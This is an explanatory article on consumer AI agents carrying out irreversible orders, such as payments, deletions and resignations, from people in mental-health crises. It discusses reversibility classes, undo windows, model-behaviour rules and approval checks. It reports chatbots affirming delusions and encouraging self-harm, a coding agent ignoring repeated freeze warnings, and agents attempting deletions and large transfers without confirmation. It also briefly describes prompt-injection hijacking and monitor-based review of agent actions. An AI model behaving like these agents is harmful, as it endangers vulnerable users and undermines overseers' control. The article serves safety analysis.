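# AI agents and irreversible requests from people whose judgment may be impaired

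## What can go wrong when a person in crisis gives orders to an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by using tools such as a browser, an email account or a payment method, whereas a chatbot only answers with text and leaves any action to the reader. The agent reads a web page or an inbox, issues a command such as opening a link or typing an address, receives the result and issues the next command, until it finishes the task or something stops it. People use agents to book travel, chase refunds and close unwanted accounts, but an agent can use the same tools to send a person's savings to a stranger or erase ten years of photographs.

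Some people who give orders to an AI agent will be manic, psychotic, suicidal, drunk or confused. They have impaired judgment, a temporary or lasting state in which people make decisions they would reject when well. An unsent draft does little harm. Irreversible actions are more dangerous because the user still has to live with the effects after recovering. These are actions whose effects neither the user nor the agent can fully undo with the means they have.

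### What consumer agents can do

Two products brought AI agents to a wide public in the autumn of 2026. Meta released Muse in the United States in early September, free for most uses. According to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026), Muse runs on its own cloud computer, where it can open a browser, fill out forms, send email and negotiate with companies for its user. It keeps working after the user closes the app. For payments, a wallet service from Stripe generates a single-use card number. Muse can also use stored passwords without the model reading them.

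OpenAI's equivalent, the dot, came out on 29 September. Each dot also has a cloud computer and a browser, and can connect to more than 4,000 apps. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, describes a demonstration in which a dot checked the calendar of someone working through dinner, suggested two food deliveries with prices, and held the chosen order until the user approved it. OpenAI opened dots to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December. In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a television drops $300 in price a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees.

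An AI agent could readily close an account. ABC News' *What to know about Meta's Muse AI agent* (2026) reports that one user said Muse had found and cancelled forgotten subscriptions. For a task like that, the agent opens the company's website, signs in with the stored password, finds the cancellation form in the settings pages and fills it in. Before the agent presses the final button, the user sees a short message describing what is about to happen and taps "approve". Moving money would work in much the same way, except that the agent would enter a payee and an amount instead of filling in a cancellation form.

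Companies currently keep some agents from taking certain actions. OpenAI trained its 2025 agent to refuse high-risk tasks like banking, a spokesperson told Sherwood News. A dot leaves password changes to its user, and Amazon has refused Muse access to its site. These limits apply to particular products, and the companies that set them could change them. OpenAI's spokesperson said in 2025 that the company meant to keep making its agent more capable.

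An agent's access also builds up over time. Voorhees, in *OpenAI's Dots*, reports that a new dot can reach only its own virtual computer and asks for each further tool when a task needs it. Voorhees found the pace comfortable and the requests natural. Time-limited permissions should help a little, and Muse uses them, according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*. But someone who connects email, shops and cloud storage over a few calm months may still have an agent that can reach all of them when a crisis begins.

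### When the agent does exactly what its user asked

Public worry about personal agents has mostly concerned two other failures. In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz warns that outsiders could take advantage of agents and that agents could exceed their instructions. He will not give commercial agents access to his own email or bank details. An outsider typically hijacks an agent by hiding commands in a web page or email that the agent reads, a technique called prompt injection. An agent that misreads its user might delete a whole folder when the user meant a single file.

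When an agent is hijacked or misreads a request, its action departs from what the user wants at that moment, so the user is best placed to catch it. Designers rely on this when they add a confirmation, a pause in which the agent shows the user a planned action and asks for approval. Confirmations work against both failures because the user can see that the plan is wrong and reject it.

When an agent asks a person in crisis to confirm a payment, the person says yes, because the amount and payee are what they intended. Making the agent better at following instructions doesn't help them, and making it faster only completes the payment sooner. The conflict is between what the person wants tonight and what they will want next month, so the agent can't detect it by comparing its plan with the instruction.

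These categories sometimes overlap. A fraudster may have talked a confused man into ordering a payment, in which case the fraudster has manipulated the user rather than the agent. A chatbot may also have helped produce the belief the user is acting on, as several cases below suggest.

### How mental states distort decisions

Mania brings high energy, little need for sleep, racing thoughts and a confidence that makes risks look small. *Bipolar and money*, by the charity Bipolar UK, lists impulsive spending and excessive generosity, such as buying expensive gifts or giving money away, as common symptoms of both mania and its milder form, hypomania. The purchases may not make sense even as treats. In *How does your mental health affect your spending?*, Murray describes Dan Holloway, who felt during manic episodes that items were calling out to him to buy them, and who collected bibles, stationery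 and backpacks. People in this state often feel better than they have for years, so they may see a request to reconsider as mere obstruction.

A severely depressed person who feels worthless and sees no future may regard photographs, friendships and savings as pointless, or as a burden on whoever will have to deal with them. Deleting an archive can then seem like tidying up. But depression also stops people from doing things they need to do, such as opening letters or paying bills, and an agent could be a real help with these. Protections for depressed users need to take that into account.

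In psychosis a person loses touch with reality, often through delusions, which are beliefs that stay fixed despite contrary evidence. Reasoning based on a delusion can be coherent. For someone convinced that a company is watching them, it makes sense to tell an agent to wipe every device and close every account, and the request may be calm, detailed and well argued. An agent that looked only for agitation or muddled language would miss the delusion behind such a request.

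Alcohol narrows attention to whatever is most immediate and makes people less restrained by distant consequences, but its effect passes within hours. Dementia erodes memory and the ability to compare options, so a person may forget having given an order and give it again. The symptoms usually get better and worse within a single day. People do not recover from most forms of dementia, so the test of what a person would decide "when well" has to refer to the wishes they held before the illness.

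Less dramatic states can also impair judgment. *ComBodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents built around human needs, notes that fatigue, grief, illness, stress or financial pressure can temporarily reduce a user's ability to judge attempts at influence. It also says that vulnerable users must keep meaningful control.

Clinicians and courts assess decision-making capacity, which is the ability to understand, weigh and communicate a choice. They judge it for a particular decision at a particular time. A diagnosis does not settle whether a decision is sound. A woman with bipolar disorder may book a holiday while hypomanic and enjoy it, and a man with early dementia may know which grandchild should have his watch.

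### Spending and debt during illness

In *Money on your mind* (2016), by the Money and Mental Health Policy Institute, a British research body, 93% of respondents said they had spent more than usual during periods of poor mental health, and 92% said they had found financial decisions harder. In addition, 74% had put off paying bills and 71% had avoided dealing with creditors. Almost 60% had borrowed more money because of their condition, according to Lipson's *Devastating impact of mental health problems on personal finances revealed* (2016).

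The Money and Mental Health Policy Institute found that 72% of respondents thought their mental health problems had made their finances worse, while 86% thought their finances had made their mental health worse. More than half had fallen behind with bills in the previous year. When the researchers asked for the main reasons, 67% chose mental health problems and 55% chose living on a low income.

MoneySavingExpert (2016), the website that Lewis founded, reports that these numbers come from a five-week online survey with 5,413 responses from people who identified themselves as having had mental health problems. People with money troubles had more reason than others to answer, there was no comparison group, and "spent more than usual" covers both minor overspending, such as a week of takeaways, and serious losses, such as a ruined pension. The survey shows that many people recognise the pattern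 in themselves, but it can't be used to estimate what share of all people with mental illness suffer serious loss.

In a survey of 500 people with bipolar disorder cited by Bipolar UK, 82% reported spending impulsively when hypomanic. In a separate survey by the Bipolar Commission, half had some debt due to their bipolar, and one in five had mounting debt beyond their control. Two in five said that worry about money had triggered a relapse, so the bills from one episode can help bring on the next.

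All of this happened without agents. Murray's respondents described staying up late to shop online or ordering from catalogues, and a manic person with a phone could already spend a great deal in one night. An agent reduces the work between the impulse and the result. A person closing a dozen accounts by hand has to find a dozen passwords and get through a dozen confirmation pages, and may tire, get distracted or fall asleep. With an agent, they can start closing all the accounts with a single sentence. It is hard to guess how much extra harm this causes, and nobody has measured it.

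### Acting on beliefs formed with a chatbot

Journalists and researchers have documented cases of people taking drastic steps after long, increasingly delusional exchanges with chatbots. An Observer investigation, republished as the Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026), follows Jim, a 51-year-old English sign-maker who began using xAI's chatbot Grok to look for ways to earn money at home. Within days he was spending hours at a time on it. Its replies agreed with his ideas about God and quantum mechanics and built on them. He stopped sleeping, and his family took him from one emergency department to another, but staff sent him home. Desperate to force a medical assessment, he eventually damaged a neighbour's property and begged the police to jail him. The authorities detained him under the Mental Health Act the same day, in April 2025.

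The staff let Jim keep his devices, and he asked Grok what he could do about his detention. Grok listed options, including an appeal. An agent could have gone further and filed the appeal on his instructions. That would have been proper even though he was in the middle of a psychotic episode, because he had every right to appeal. A rule that blocked all orders from people in his condition would have blocked this one too.

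In other cases, the harm was smaller or harder to measure. Micky Small, a 54-year-old writer in Los Angeles, went to a beach one evening in April 2025 to meet a soulmate who never came, according to CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*. The Observer counted at least 26 lawsuits and reported cases alleging wrongful death or serious psychiatric harm, and the Human Line, a support group, had collected 376 further accounts from users. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) assembles 18 reported cases of severe harm. It also cites instances in which chatbots told people with managed schizophrenia that their diagnoses were wrong, after which the illness returned.

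*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study of the conversations themselves. The team, centred on Stanford University, obtained the chat histories of 19 people from users or family members who described the experience as psychologically harmful. The histories held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The researchers wrote 28 codes for things a user or chatbot might express, such as a delusional belief or a claim to be sentient, and had a language model apply them to every message. They checked 560 messages by hand, and the model matched the majority human verdict on 77.9% of them.

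Delusional thinking appeared in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the conversation in 37.5% of their messages and presented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. Nine of the users developed pseudoscientific theories, including some about faster-than-light travel. The team confirmed 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts. When users expressed such thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. The chatbots encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases by the paper's main count, although one passage gives the figure as 17%.

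Several users took the beliefs beyond the chat. One tried to found a church, and two felt they had to bring their discoveries to the media, security agencies or scientific institutions. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Stanford HAI's *AI’s ‘Delusional Spirals’ (and What to Do About Them)* (2026), the university's own account of the research, reports ruined relationships and careers. Journalists had independently confirmed the events described in some participants' logs.

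The study cannot show how common these cases are, because Moore and colleagues recruited people who already believed that a chatbot had harmed them and left out logs with no sign of delusion. Transcripts also cannot show whether the chatbot caused the illness or whether it would have developed anyway. In addition, 81% of the chats were with GPT-4o, a notably flattering model that OpenAI has since retired.

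*DelusionEval* (2026) turned transcripts from 18 such users into a test and found that current chatbots still show behaviours typical of these spirals. Models vary considerably, though. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher whose results the Pulitzer Center piece reports, put five leading models through a simulated conversation that grew steadily more delusional. Three affirmed the delusions and sometimes gave advice on how to act on them. The other two, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, were consistently safe and became safer as the conversation grew more disturbing.

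Talking to these systems can also help people in a crisis. *Seeking Late Night Life Lines* (2025), a survey and interview study, describes many users who calmed down or reached another person with the help of a conversation with an AI.

In all of these cases, the person had to carry out the actions themselves. There seems to be no published case of an agent carrying out a ruinous order for someone in such a state. This is weak reassurance, because Muse and dots are only months old and people who regret what they did in an episode rarely publicise it.

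Simulated tests give some idea of what can go wrong. *AgentAbstain* (2026) tests whether agents hold back when they should not act. In one task, the models went ahead with an irreversible mass deletion without asking for confirmation. In another, they tried to transfer $5 million from a personal checking account and failed only because the account lacked the funds. Neither task depended on the user's state of mind, and commercial products add approval steps. Still, the models did not pause at an implausible sum, which is a much clearer warning than anything a depressed or deluded user is likely to type.

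### Three invented cases

The following cases are fictional. Each assumes an agent that has the access it needs and follows its instructions correctly.

Suppose a man in a manic episode has barely slept for four nights. At 3 a.m. he orders his agent to send all his savings to a venture run by a stranger he met online that evening. The venture may be honest. The account is his, and when the agent asks him to confirm, he does so within seconds, annoyed at the delay. Three weeks later he has recovered and cannot understand what he saw in the venture.

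A woman with severe depression tells her agent to erase her photographs and close her email and social media accounts. She is polite and brief, and she gives no reason. She thinks she is sparing her family the trouble of sorting through it all. The order could be a sign that she is thinking of suicide, and if she recovers, she will want the photographs back.

**The leaving-home case.** A woman is about to leave a violent partner who knows her passwords and tracks her movements through her phone. Late at night, she orders her agent to immediately close several accounts and delete her location history. She is frightened and her messages are full of typing errors, but her judgment is sound. She has planned this for weeks, and she has perhaps an hour before he comes home. Her order looks more alarming than the one in the deletion case to an agent that sees only the text. A day's delay might save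 the photographs of the woman in that case, but here it could let the partner find her.

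## Which actions can be undone, by whom and for how long?

The depressed woman who tells her agent to erase her photographs may be able to get them back. If they are in Google Photos and the agent moves them to the trash, she has 30 days to restore them herself. If the agent also empties the trash, she loses them that night. Both actions follow her order, so the harm depends partly on how the agent and the service carry it out.

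### How software leaves a way back

A word processor can undo an edit because it keeps the earlier version in memory. An agent mostly acts on systems that belong to other people, and those may have no undo command. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes changes to an agent's own context from changes to the outside world. Software can always undo the first kind by cutting off the latest part of the context, but how to undo the second depends on what kind of action the agent took.

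Many services use soft deletion, hiding an item at first and erasing it later. According to Google's *Delete photos & videos*, a photo stays in the trash for 30 days and is then permanently deleted. Deleting a photo also removes it from shared albums and from other devices that have backup turned on. When the trash is full, the app offers to delete new items permanently, and an agent clicking through prompts might well accept.

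Closed accounts often have a grace period. Microsoft gives users 30 or 60 days to reopen an account by signing in and entering a security code. They get their content and purchases back, but not the subscription time that passed while the account was closed. Google says only that people may be able to recover a deleted personal account, but may not if they deleted it a while ago. For accounts managed by an employer or school, Google's *Restore a recently deleted user* gives a limit of 20 days. Only an administrator with the right privilege can restore these accounts, and Google warns that it usually takes up to 24 hours and occasionally five days.

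Senders have much less time to undo an email. Gmail waits 5, 10, 20 or 30 seconds before sending a message, depending on the user's setting, and the sender can cancel it during that delay, as Google's *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds* explains. After that, the sender cannot recall the message, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*.

Where a service offers no way to undo a change, the agent's own software can save a copy first. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a system in which every tool has three parts: one saves whatever a reversal would need, one makes the change, and one can restore the old state. Before a command that wipes a database, for instance, the first part copies the database's structure and contents, because they can't be reconstructed afterwards. The system deletes the copy when the task ends, so it can reverse mistakes during the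 task but can't help someone who regrets the task a month later. *L3M* (2026) describes a design that saves the old contents of each file in a version history before writing to it. The system also won't start if any tool is labelled as easier to undo than its effects allow.

Some actions can't be reversed, only compensated for, with a refund or a second action that offsets the first. *Revisable by Design* traces its classes to the saga pattern from database research (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987), which splits a long job into small steps and pairs each with another that compensates for it. For example, if an agent books a flight and then finds no hotel, it cancels the flight, though the traveller may still lose a fee.

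Agent developers have had little reason to compete on making actions reversible. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that none of the benchmarks it examines scores whether an agent left a way to reverse what it did. The benchmarks count a payment or deletion as correct if it completes the task.

### Five classes of action

Ideally, an agent would know before it acts whether the action can be undone. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five reversibility classes, based on how fully someone can undo or make up for an action's effects. They applied these classes to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services.

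| Class | What it means | Suggested default for the agent | Share of the 536 tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes, as when it reads a file | Act alone | 62.1% |
| R1, restorable | The user can put back the exact earlier state, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 5.8% |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask, or stay within a budget approved in advance | 3.4% |
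| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs another person, an outside process or unlimited effort; changes to access, passwords and availability also belong here | Ask every time | 7.3% |
| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, destruction beyond recovery, or anything else that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without explicit permission | 21.5% |

R1 is the demanding class because exact restoration has three conditions. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, in a version history or a copy made beforehand. The user must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. A log of what happened may meet the first condition but fail the other two. An employee's deleted work account fails the second because an administrator has to restore it.

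The third condition leads to the scheme's strictest rule. If an agent deliberately delivers content to outsiders, the action is R4 even when the user can later delete the stored message, because neither deletion nor a backup can undo what people have already read. A company that runs an agent may lower other labels if it records its reason, but it may not lower this one while the action still discloses something. Tools that the software doesn't recognise are also R4, unless trusted hints from the tool's maker support a lower label. A call with several effects gets the label of its worst effect.

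Designers disagree about whether a sent message can be undone. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which presents a system for agents that operate apps through the screen, treats an erroneous notification as something the agent can offset by sending a cancellation. That is reasonable for a wrong meeting time but much less convincing for a message in which a psychotic man accuses his sister of poisoning him, where Waghmare and Sufi's rule fits better. Before the user rolls anything back, the system's interface does mark the effects it can't undo or offset, so that the user doesn't mistake a partial undo for a full one.

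The software that accompanies the five classes asks the user to confirm R2, R3 and R4 actions and leaves the other two classes to the app's existing rules. So even an R4 action requires only confirmation, which a person in crisis will usually give.

### How well the labels hold up

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are labeled R4. Waghmare and Sufi drafted these labels with help from AI, and they describe the shares as counts of draft judgments, which don't measure how often agents take irreversible actions in practice. Many of the tools are also meant for programmers and businesses rather than for someone closing a shopping account.

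Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Of those ratings, 75 matched the draft, 67 were higher and six were lower. This was a weak check, since Sufi is a co-author and approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI had proposed them. The two authors say that the match rate does not estimate accuracy or measure agreement between independent people. More worryingly, the review covered all 31 tools with the draft label R1, and only one kept it. Fifteen moved to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Mistakes in R1 matter most because it is the class in which an agent may change something first and tell the user afterwards.

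Tool makers can already attach simple hints to their tools, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but no hint exists for an action that someone can compensate for. Waghmare and Sufi were able to compare the hints with their own draft labels for 481 tools and found 118 differences. An agent relying on the hints would have gone ahead for 20 tools where the draft labels called for approval, and would have asked for approval unnecessarily for 41.

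To estimate how often such a system would interrupt people, the paper counts the points at which its software would have asked for approval in 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In the 1,209 runs where the agent was doing ordinary tasks, such as handling airline and retail customers, the software would have asked 1,904 times, or about 1.6 times per run. A crude rule that asks before every change would have asked 1,895 times. Of the 770 ordinary runs that had succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request.

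The classes therefore didn't reduce interruptions, as Waghmare and Sufi acknowledge, but the classes did catch more attacks. The other 949 runs contained prompt injections, and in 29 of them the researchers could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their software would have paused all 29 actions, while the crude rule would have paused 18. The whole gain came from treating a visit to a web page as a possible leak of data, which is little help with a user's own ruinous order. Because the runs were recordings, nobody knows whether users would have approved or refused the paused actions. Waghmare and Sufi say they have not shown any reduction in real harm.

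The researchers also tested whether actions labeled as reversible could be undone. In one set of tests, an agent edited a text file and they then restored the earlier version. Restoring the whole file brought back the original every time, but it also erased any edits someone else had made after the agent's. A more careful method that merged the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the later one when the two were in different paragraphs. When both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

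Similar problems appeared in tests with Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files, and SQLite, a small database program. The standard way to undo a Git commit (a saved set of changes) worked in ordinary conditions but lost information when the user was halfway through merging two versions. Deleting a table that the agent had added to a database made the database look exactly as it had before, but also destroyed a row that someone had entered in the meantime. Reversing a change to existing data worked when the researchers had saved the old values and nobody had changed the same row since.

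Whether closing a browser tab could be fully undone depended on the browser and the type of text field. In the versions tested, reopening the tab restored unsaved text from a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in a richer editor was lost in all three.

These were small tests on artificial files, with scenarios chosen to test particular claims, so they don't give a general rate of successful recovery. But the problem of losing later work is probably worse in a mental health crisis. Someone who restores everything to the night a six-week episode began will also erase any sensible changes they made during it.

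### An earlier attempt to measure what is lost

A class doesn't record how much is at stake. Losing a shopping list and losing a family archive can both be R4, and Waghmare and Sufi deliberately leave severity to other checks. Researchers at DeepMind had earlier tried to put a number on the loss. They worked with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, and they wanted it to finish a task without doing needless damage on the way. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtracted a penalty from the reward:

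d(s; s′) = (1/|S|) · Σₓ max(R(s′; x) − R(s; x), 0)

Here s is the state the agent has brought about, s′ is a baseline such as the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing, and |S| is the number of possible states. R(s; x) measures how easily the agent can get from s to another state x. In the simplest version, it is 1 if the agent can be sure of getting there eventually and 0 if it never can. The formula averages how much harder the agent has made it to reach each state x. A state that has become easier to reach counts as zero.

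In a world with only two states, "photographs kept" and "photographs erased", an agent can move from the first to the second but not back. If the agent erases photographs that would have been kept had it done nothing, the reachability of "kept" falls from 1 to 0 and that of "erased" stays at 1. The penalty is the average of the two reductions, (1 + 0)/2 = ½. If the agent leaves the photographs alone, the penalty is 0.

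An older measure depended only on whether the agent could still return to the baseline, so it penalized breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues compared this measure with relative reachability in simple grid worlds. In one, the agent had to move a box to reach its goal, and could either push it aside or jam it permanently into a corner. The agent took the short route and jammed the box under the older measure, but took a longer route and pushed it aside under relative reachability.

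The choice of baseline mattered just as much. If the baseline is the state of the world at the start, the agent has a reason to stop anyone from changing anything. In a simulated sushi restaurant, it took a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer couldn't eat it. If the baseline is what would have happened without the agent, the agent can end up undoing its own work. One agent earned its reward by saving a vase from falling off a belt, then put the vase back because it would have broken without the agent. The researchers' remedy was to compare each action with doing nothing at that one step.

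Two years later the group revised this remedy in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020). In the paper's example, an agent opens a door to go to the shop, and wind will then blow in and break a vase unless the agent closes the door. A step-by-step comparison gives the agent no reason to close it, because once the door is open, the vase breaks by default. The agent does have a reason if the comparison is with a world in which it never opened the door. The paper also argues that side effects matter because people may later want to do other things in the same surroundings. Its method rewards the agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable, but only those that would have been achievable without the agent. Without this limit, the agent would usually gain by preventing a two-state world from moving out of its first state, even if that world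 would change by default.

The exact calculation was not feasible in anything larger than a grid world, and *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), a set of larger simulated worlds for testing side effects, listed the method as needing more research. *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) reported some success in those worlds with a related method, which penalises changes in the agent's ability to reach randomly generated goals. A single such goal was enough to avoid many side effects. Developers of today's language-model agents mostly give them written rules about side effects instead.

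A penalty of this kind wouldn't have saved the depressed woman's photographs anyway, because erasing the archive was the agent's task. Krakovna and colleagues wanted an agent that avoids breaking vases but still breaks eggs when someone asks for an omelette, so they set the penalty low enough for the task to outweigh it.

### Eight everyday requests

Waghmare and Sufi did not rate the requests below. The classes follow from their definitions, and several depend on the provider.

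| Request | Who can reverse it | For how long | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Close an email account | The user, by signing in again | 30 or 60 days at Microsoft; no fixed period for a personal Google account | R3, then R4 |
| Pay by card | The shop, through a refund, or the card company, through a dispute | Depends on the shop and the card company | R2 if a refund is certain, otherwise R3 |
| Send a bank transfer | Usually the recipient, perhaps with the bank's help | No dependable period | R3 |
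| Send cryptocurrency | Only the recipient | No window | R4 |
| Delete photographs | The user, from the trash | 30 days in Google Photos; none once the trash is empty | R1, then R4 |
| Email a resignation letter | The user before it leaves; afterwards only the employer | 5 to 30 seconds in Gmail | R4 for the message, R3 for the job |
| Cancel insurance | The insurer, if it agrees to restore the cover | Depends on the insurer | R3 |
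| Publish a post | The user can remove the post, but nobody can make readers forget it | Until someone reads it | R4 |

The scheme classes closing an email account as R3, even though the user can reopen it in minutes, because it puts every change of access in that class. Waghmare and Sufi list this broad grouping among the scheme's weaknesses. When a customer cancels insurance, the gap in cover is often worse than the paperwork needed to restore it. An insurer may take the customer back in March and still refuse to pay for a pipe that burst in February.

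If a manic man sends his savings to a stranger, whether he can get them back depends largely on how he paid. According to the FTC's *What To Know About Cryptocurrency*, a guide from the American consumer protection agency, someone who pays in cryptocurrency can usually get the money back only if the recipient returns it, whereas card companies have a process for disputed purchases. The NCLC, an American centre for consumer law, notes that bank wires generally lack the protections of other electronic transfers. Military Consumer, a US government site, lists wires, payment apps and cryptocurrency as ways of paying that make money hard to recover. Even a card may not help him much, because disputes are for purchases that went wrong. If the stranger delivers what was promised, his only reason for a refund is that he changed his mind, unless he has a legal right to withdraw.

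A resignation can be hard to take back even when everyone knows the person was upset. *How to resign*, guidance from Britain's workplace advice body, Acas, says an employer need not accept a withdrawal but should seriously consider it, especially if the person changed their mind very quickly or a health condition had affected their state of mind. In *R Omar v Epping Forest District Citizens Advice* (2023), a supervisor resigned during a row with his manager and asked four days later to take it back. The Employment Appeal Tribunal confirmed that nobody can withdraw notice without the other side's agreement. But it said the words count as a resignation only if a reasonable person in the recipient's position would think the speaker really intended them and was in their "right mind". It sent the case back for a fresh hearing.

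The same test applies to written words, which can be a problem for people who use agents. Someone who resigns by shouting and swearing gives the employer visible grounds for doubt. If a manic employee has an agent write the resignation letter, it may be courteous, give the correct notice period and look entirely rational. A judge may still consider later events to work out what the employee intended at the time.

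Undo windows endanger the woman in the leaving-home case. Her partner knows her passwords, so he can restore anything she puts in the trash, and he may be able to reopen an account if he also gets the security code. She needs the deletion to be permanent. An agent that always chose the most reversible method without telling her would leave her wrongly believing that her traces were gone.

### When an undo comes too late

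Even when a service restores everything, the person sometimes can't return to their earlier situation. In the Omar case, by the supervisor's account, he and his manager agreed on the afternoon of the row that they could go on working together, but two days later she had decided they couldn't. A refund can restore a bank balance too late to stop a rent payment from failing. Waghmare and Sufi make the same point about compensation in general, that an action can cause serious harm or affect other people before anyone compensates for it.

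Krakovna and colleagues noticed a version of this problem in their formula, which counts every state equally although people care far more about some than others. They suggested adding weights learned from human feedback. A personal agent would have to collect that feedback while the user is well, because a woman who thinks during a depressive episode that her photographs are worthless would give them a weight near zero.

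The other limit is time, because an undo window helps only a person who recovers before it closes, and episodes of mania or depression often last for weeks or months. The man in the manic episode recovers after three weeks. If he had also put his photographs in the trash on the first night, he would have nine days left to restore them. If his employer had deleted his work account that night at his request, the 20-day window for restoring it would have closed the day before he recovered. His chance to recall any email he had sent would have ended at about 3.01 a.m. on the first night.

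Providers can also shorten these periods. Android Authority's *Google Photos just halved the time you have to rescue trashed pictures* (2026) reports that in September Google cut the time backed-up photographs stay in the trash from 60 days to 30. The article calls the change a downgrade but questions whether anything would happen in a few more weeks to change the mind of someone who has already had several. A depressed user could recover in that time and no longer want the photographs deleted.

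The person also has to know that the window exists. Someone coming out of an episode may not remember every instruction they gave, and people who are still low often avoid opening messages. An agent could help by keeping a dated list of what it deleted and closed, and by reminding the user a few days before each deadline. If it closed the user's email account, it would have to send the reminders elsewhere.

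## What do today's agents check before they act?

Checks before an agent acts matter a lot if the undo window can close before the person recovers. Companies train their models to follow written rules about when to go ahead, ask or refuse. They also build checks into the software around the model, such as an approval screen that the model can't skip. Training only makes a behaviour likely, so a model can still break a written rule that the software doesn't enforce. *Should Your AI Agent Ask First or Act First?* (2026), an article by the marketing agency Digital Applied, lists a July 2025 case in which an agent from the coding company Replit ignored 11 warnings in capital letters to freeze all changes.

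### The written rules

The Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025), which sets out how OpenAI's models should behave, assigns each instruction a level of authority, and instructions with more authority override those with less. Developers and users can't override platform-level rules, so a user shouldn't be able to talk the model out of one by insisting that a matter is urgent. Within those rules, OpenAI wants users and developers to have as much control as possible.

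The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec asks an agent to work within a scope of autonomy agreed with the user. The scope covers what the agent may do, which side effects are acceptable and when it has to stop and ask. The agent should keep side effects small and make backups before irreversible steps. If a request looks like a mistake, the agent should raise the concern and then respect the user's final decision.

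An agent following these rules would probably give the man sending his savings to a stranger at 3 a.m. one polite warning, then make the payment. The payment is within scope because he ordered it, and it is the whole task rather than a side effect. The rule about backups could do more for the depressed woman, since an agent that copied her photographs before erasing them would let her recover them later. But it would have to tell her about the copy, and she might ask it to erase that too.

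In October 2025, OpenAI also extended its self-harm guidance to cover signs of delusions and mania. Under this guidance, the model should acknowledge what the person feels without reinforcing false or dangerous ideas. The guidance is mainly about replies, so an agent could follow it by answering the manic man kindly and declining to call the venture brilliant, yet still send the money because the decision is his.

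Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, which describes how its Claude models should think and behave, has a similar tension. Anthropic wants Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, but also to care about their long-term wellbeing and not just what they want right now. When a legal activity endangers only the person asking for help, Claude should generally lean towards respecting that person's autonomy. Anthropic also asks Claude to be especially careful with destructive actions, on the grounds that pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before one.

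The part about long-term wellbeing gives Claude a reason to hesitate over an order like the depressed woman's, if it notices that something is wrong. But Anthropic recommends pausing before a destructive action to ask a human, and with a personal agent that human is usually the person who gave the order.

### Permissions and approval cards

OpenAI has built several checks into its products on top of these rules. Its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes four settings for the apps a user connects to ChatGPT. Under the strictest, ChatGPT asks before it reads anything or makes any change. Under the next, it can read freely but asks before making changes. The third lets it take low-risk actions without asking, while riskier ones may need confirmation or may not go ahead. The loosest allows every supported action without further prompts, and OpenAI labels it as elevated risk. This last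 setting isn't in the usual account-wide menu but may be available for a single app or account.

When ChatGPT needs approval, it shows a card with the app's name and the proposed action. The user can decline, allow the action once, or allow future low-risk actions as well. Some cards also have an "always allow" button, but OpenAI omits it for actions that need additional safety review. OpenAI says an action may need this review if it affects another service, exposes sensitive information or is hard to undo. Its examples include sending an email, deleting a file, changing security settings and making a purchase. This is close to sorting actions by reversibility class, although OpenAI uses broad descriptions instead of formal labels.

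Users can loosen the permission settings themselves. Someone in a manic episode who finds the approval cards irritating can do so from the menu, and may tap "always allow" wherever it appears. Someone who loosened the settings months earlier to save time may have forgotten doing so.

OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots' rules for taking action, a feature called Custom Rules for the user's own preferences, and a separate check before a dot acts. OpenAI says it wants to leave important decisions to the user.

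### A second model as a reviewer

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's tool for programmers, uses a second agent to review some of the first agent's actions. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can edit certain files and run commands without reaching the rest of the computer or the internet. Before acting outside the sandbox, it sends a request to the second agent, which approves or refuses it after considering what the user intended, the security policy and the likely effects.

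The reviewer is separate from Codex because Codex is trained to finish the task and so has a reason to treat an approval step as an obstacle. The reviewer only judges whether an action should run. When it refuses, it gives a reason, and in more than half of cases Codex then finds an acceptable way to continue. After repeated refusals, the system stops the run.

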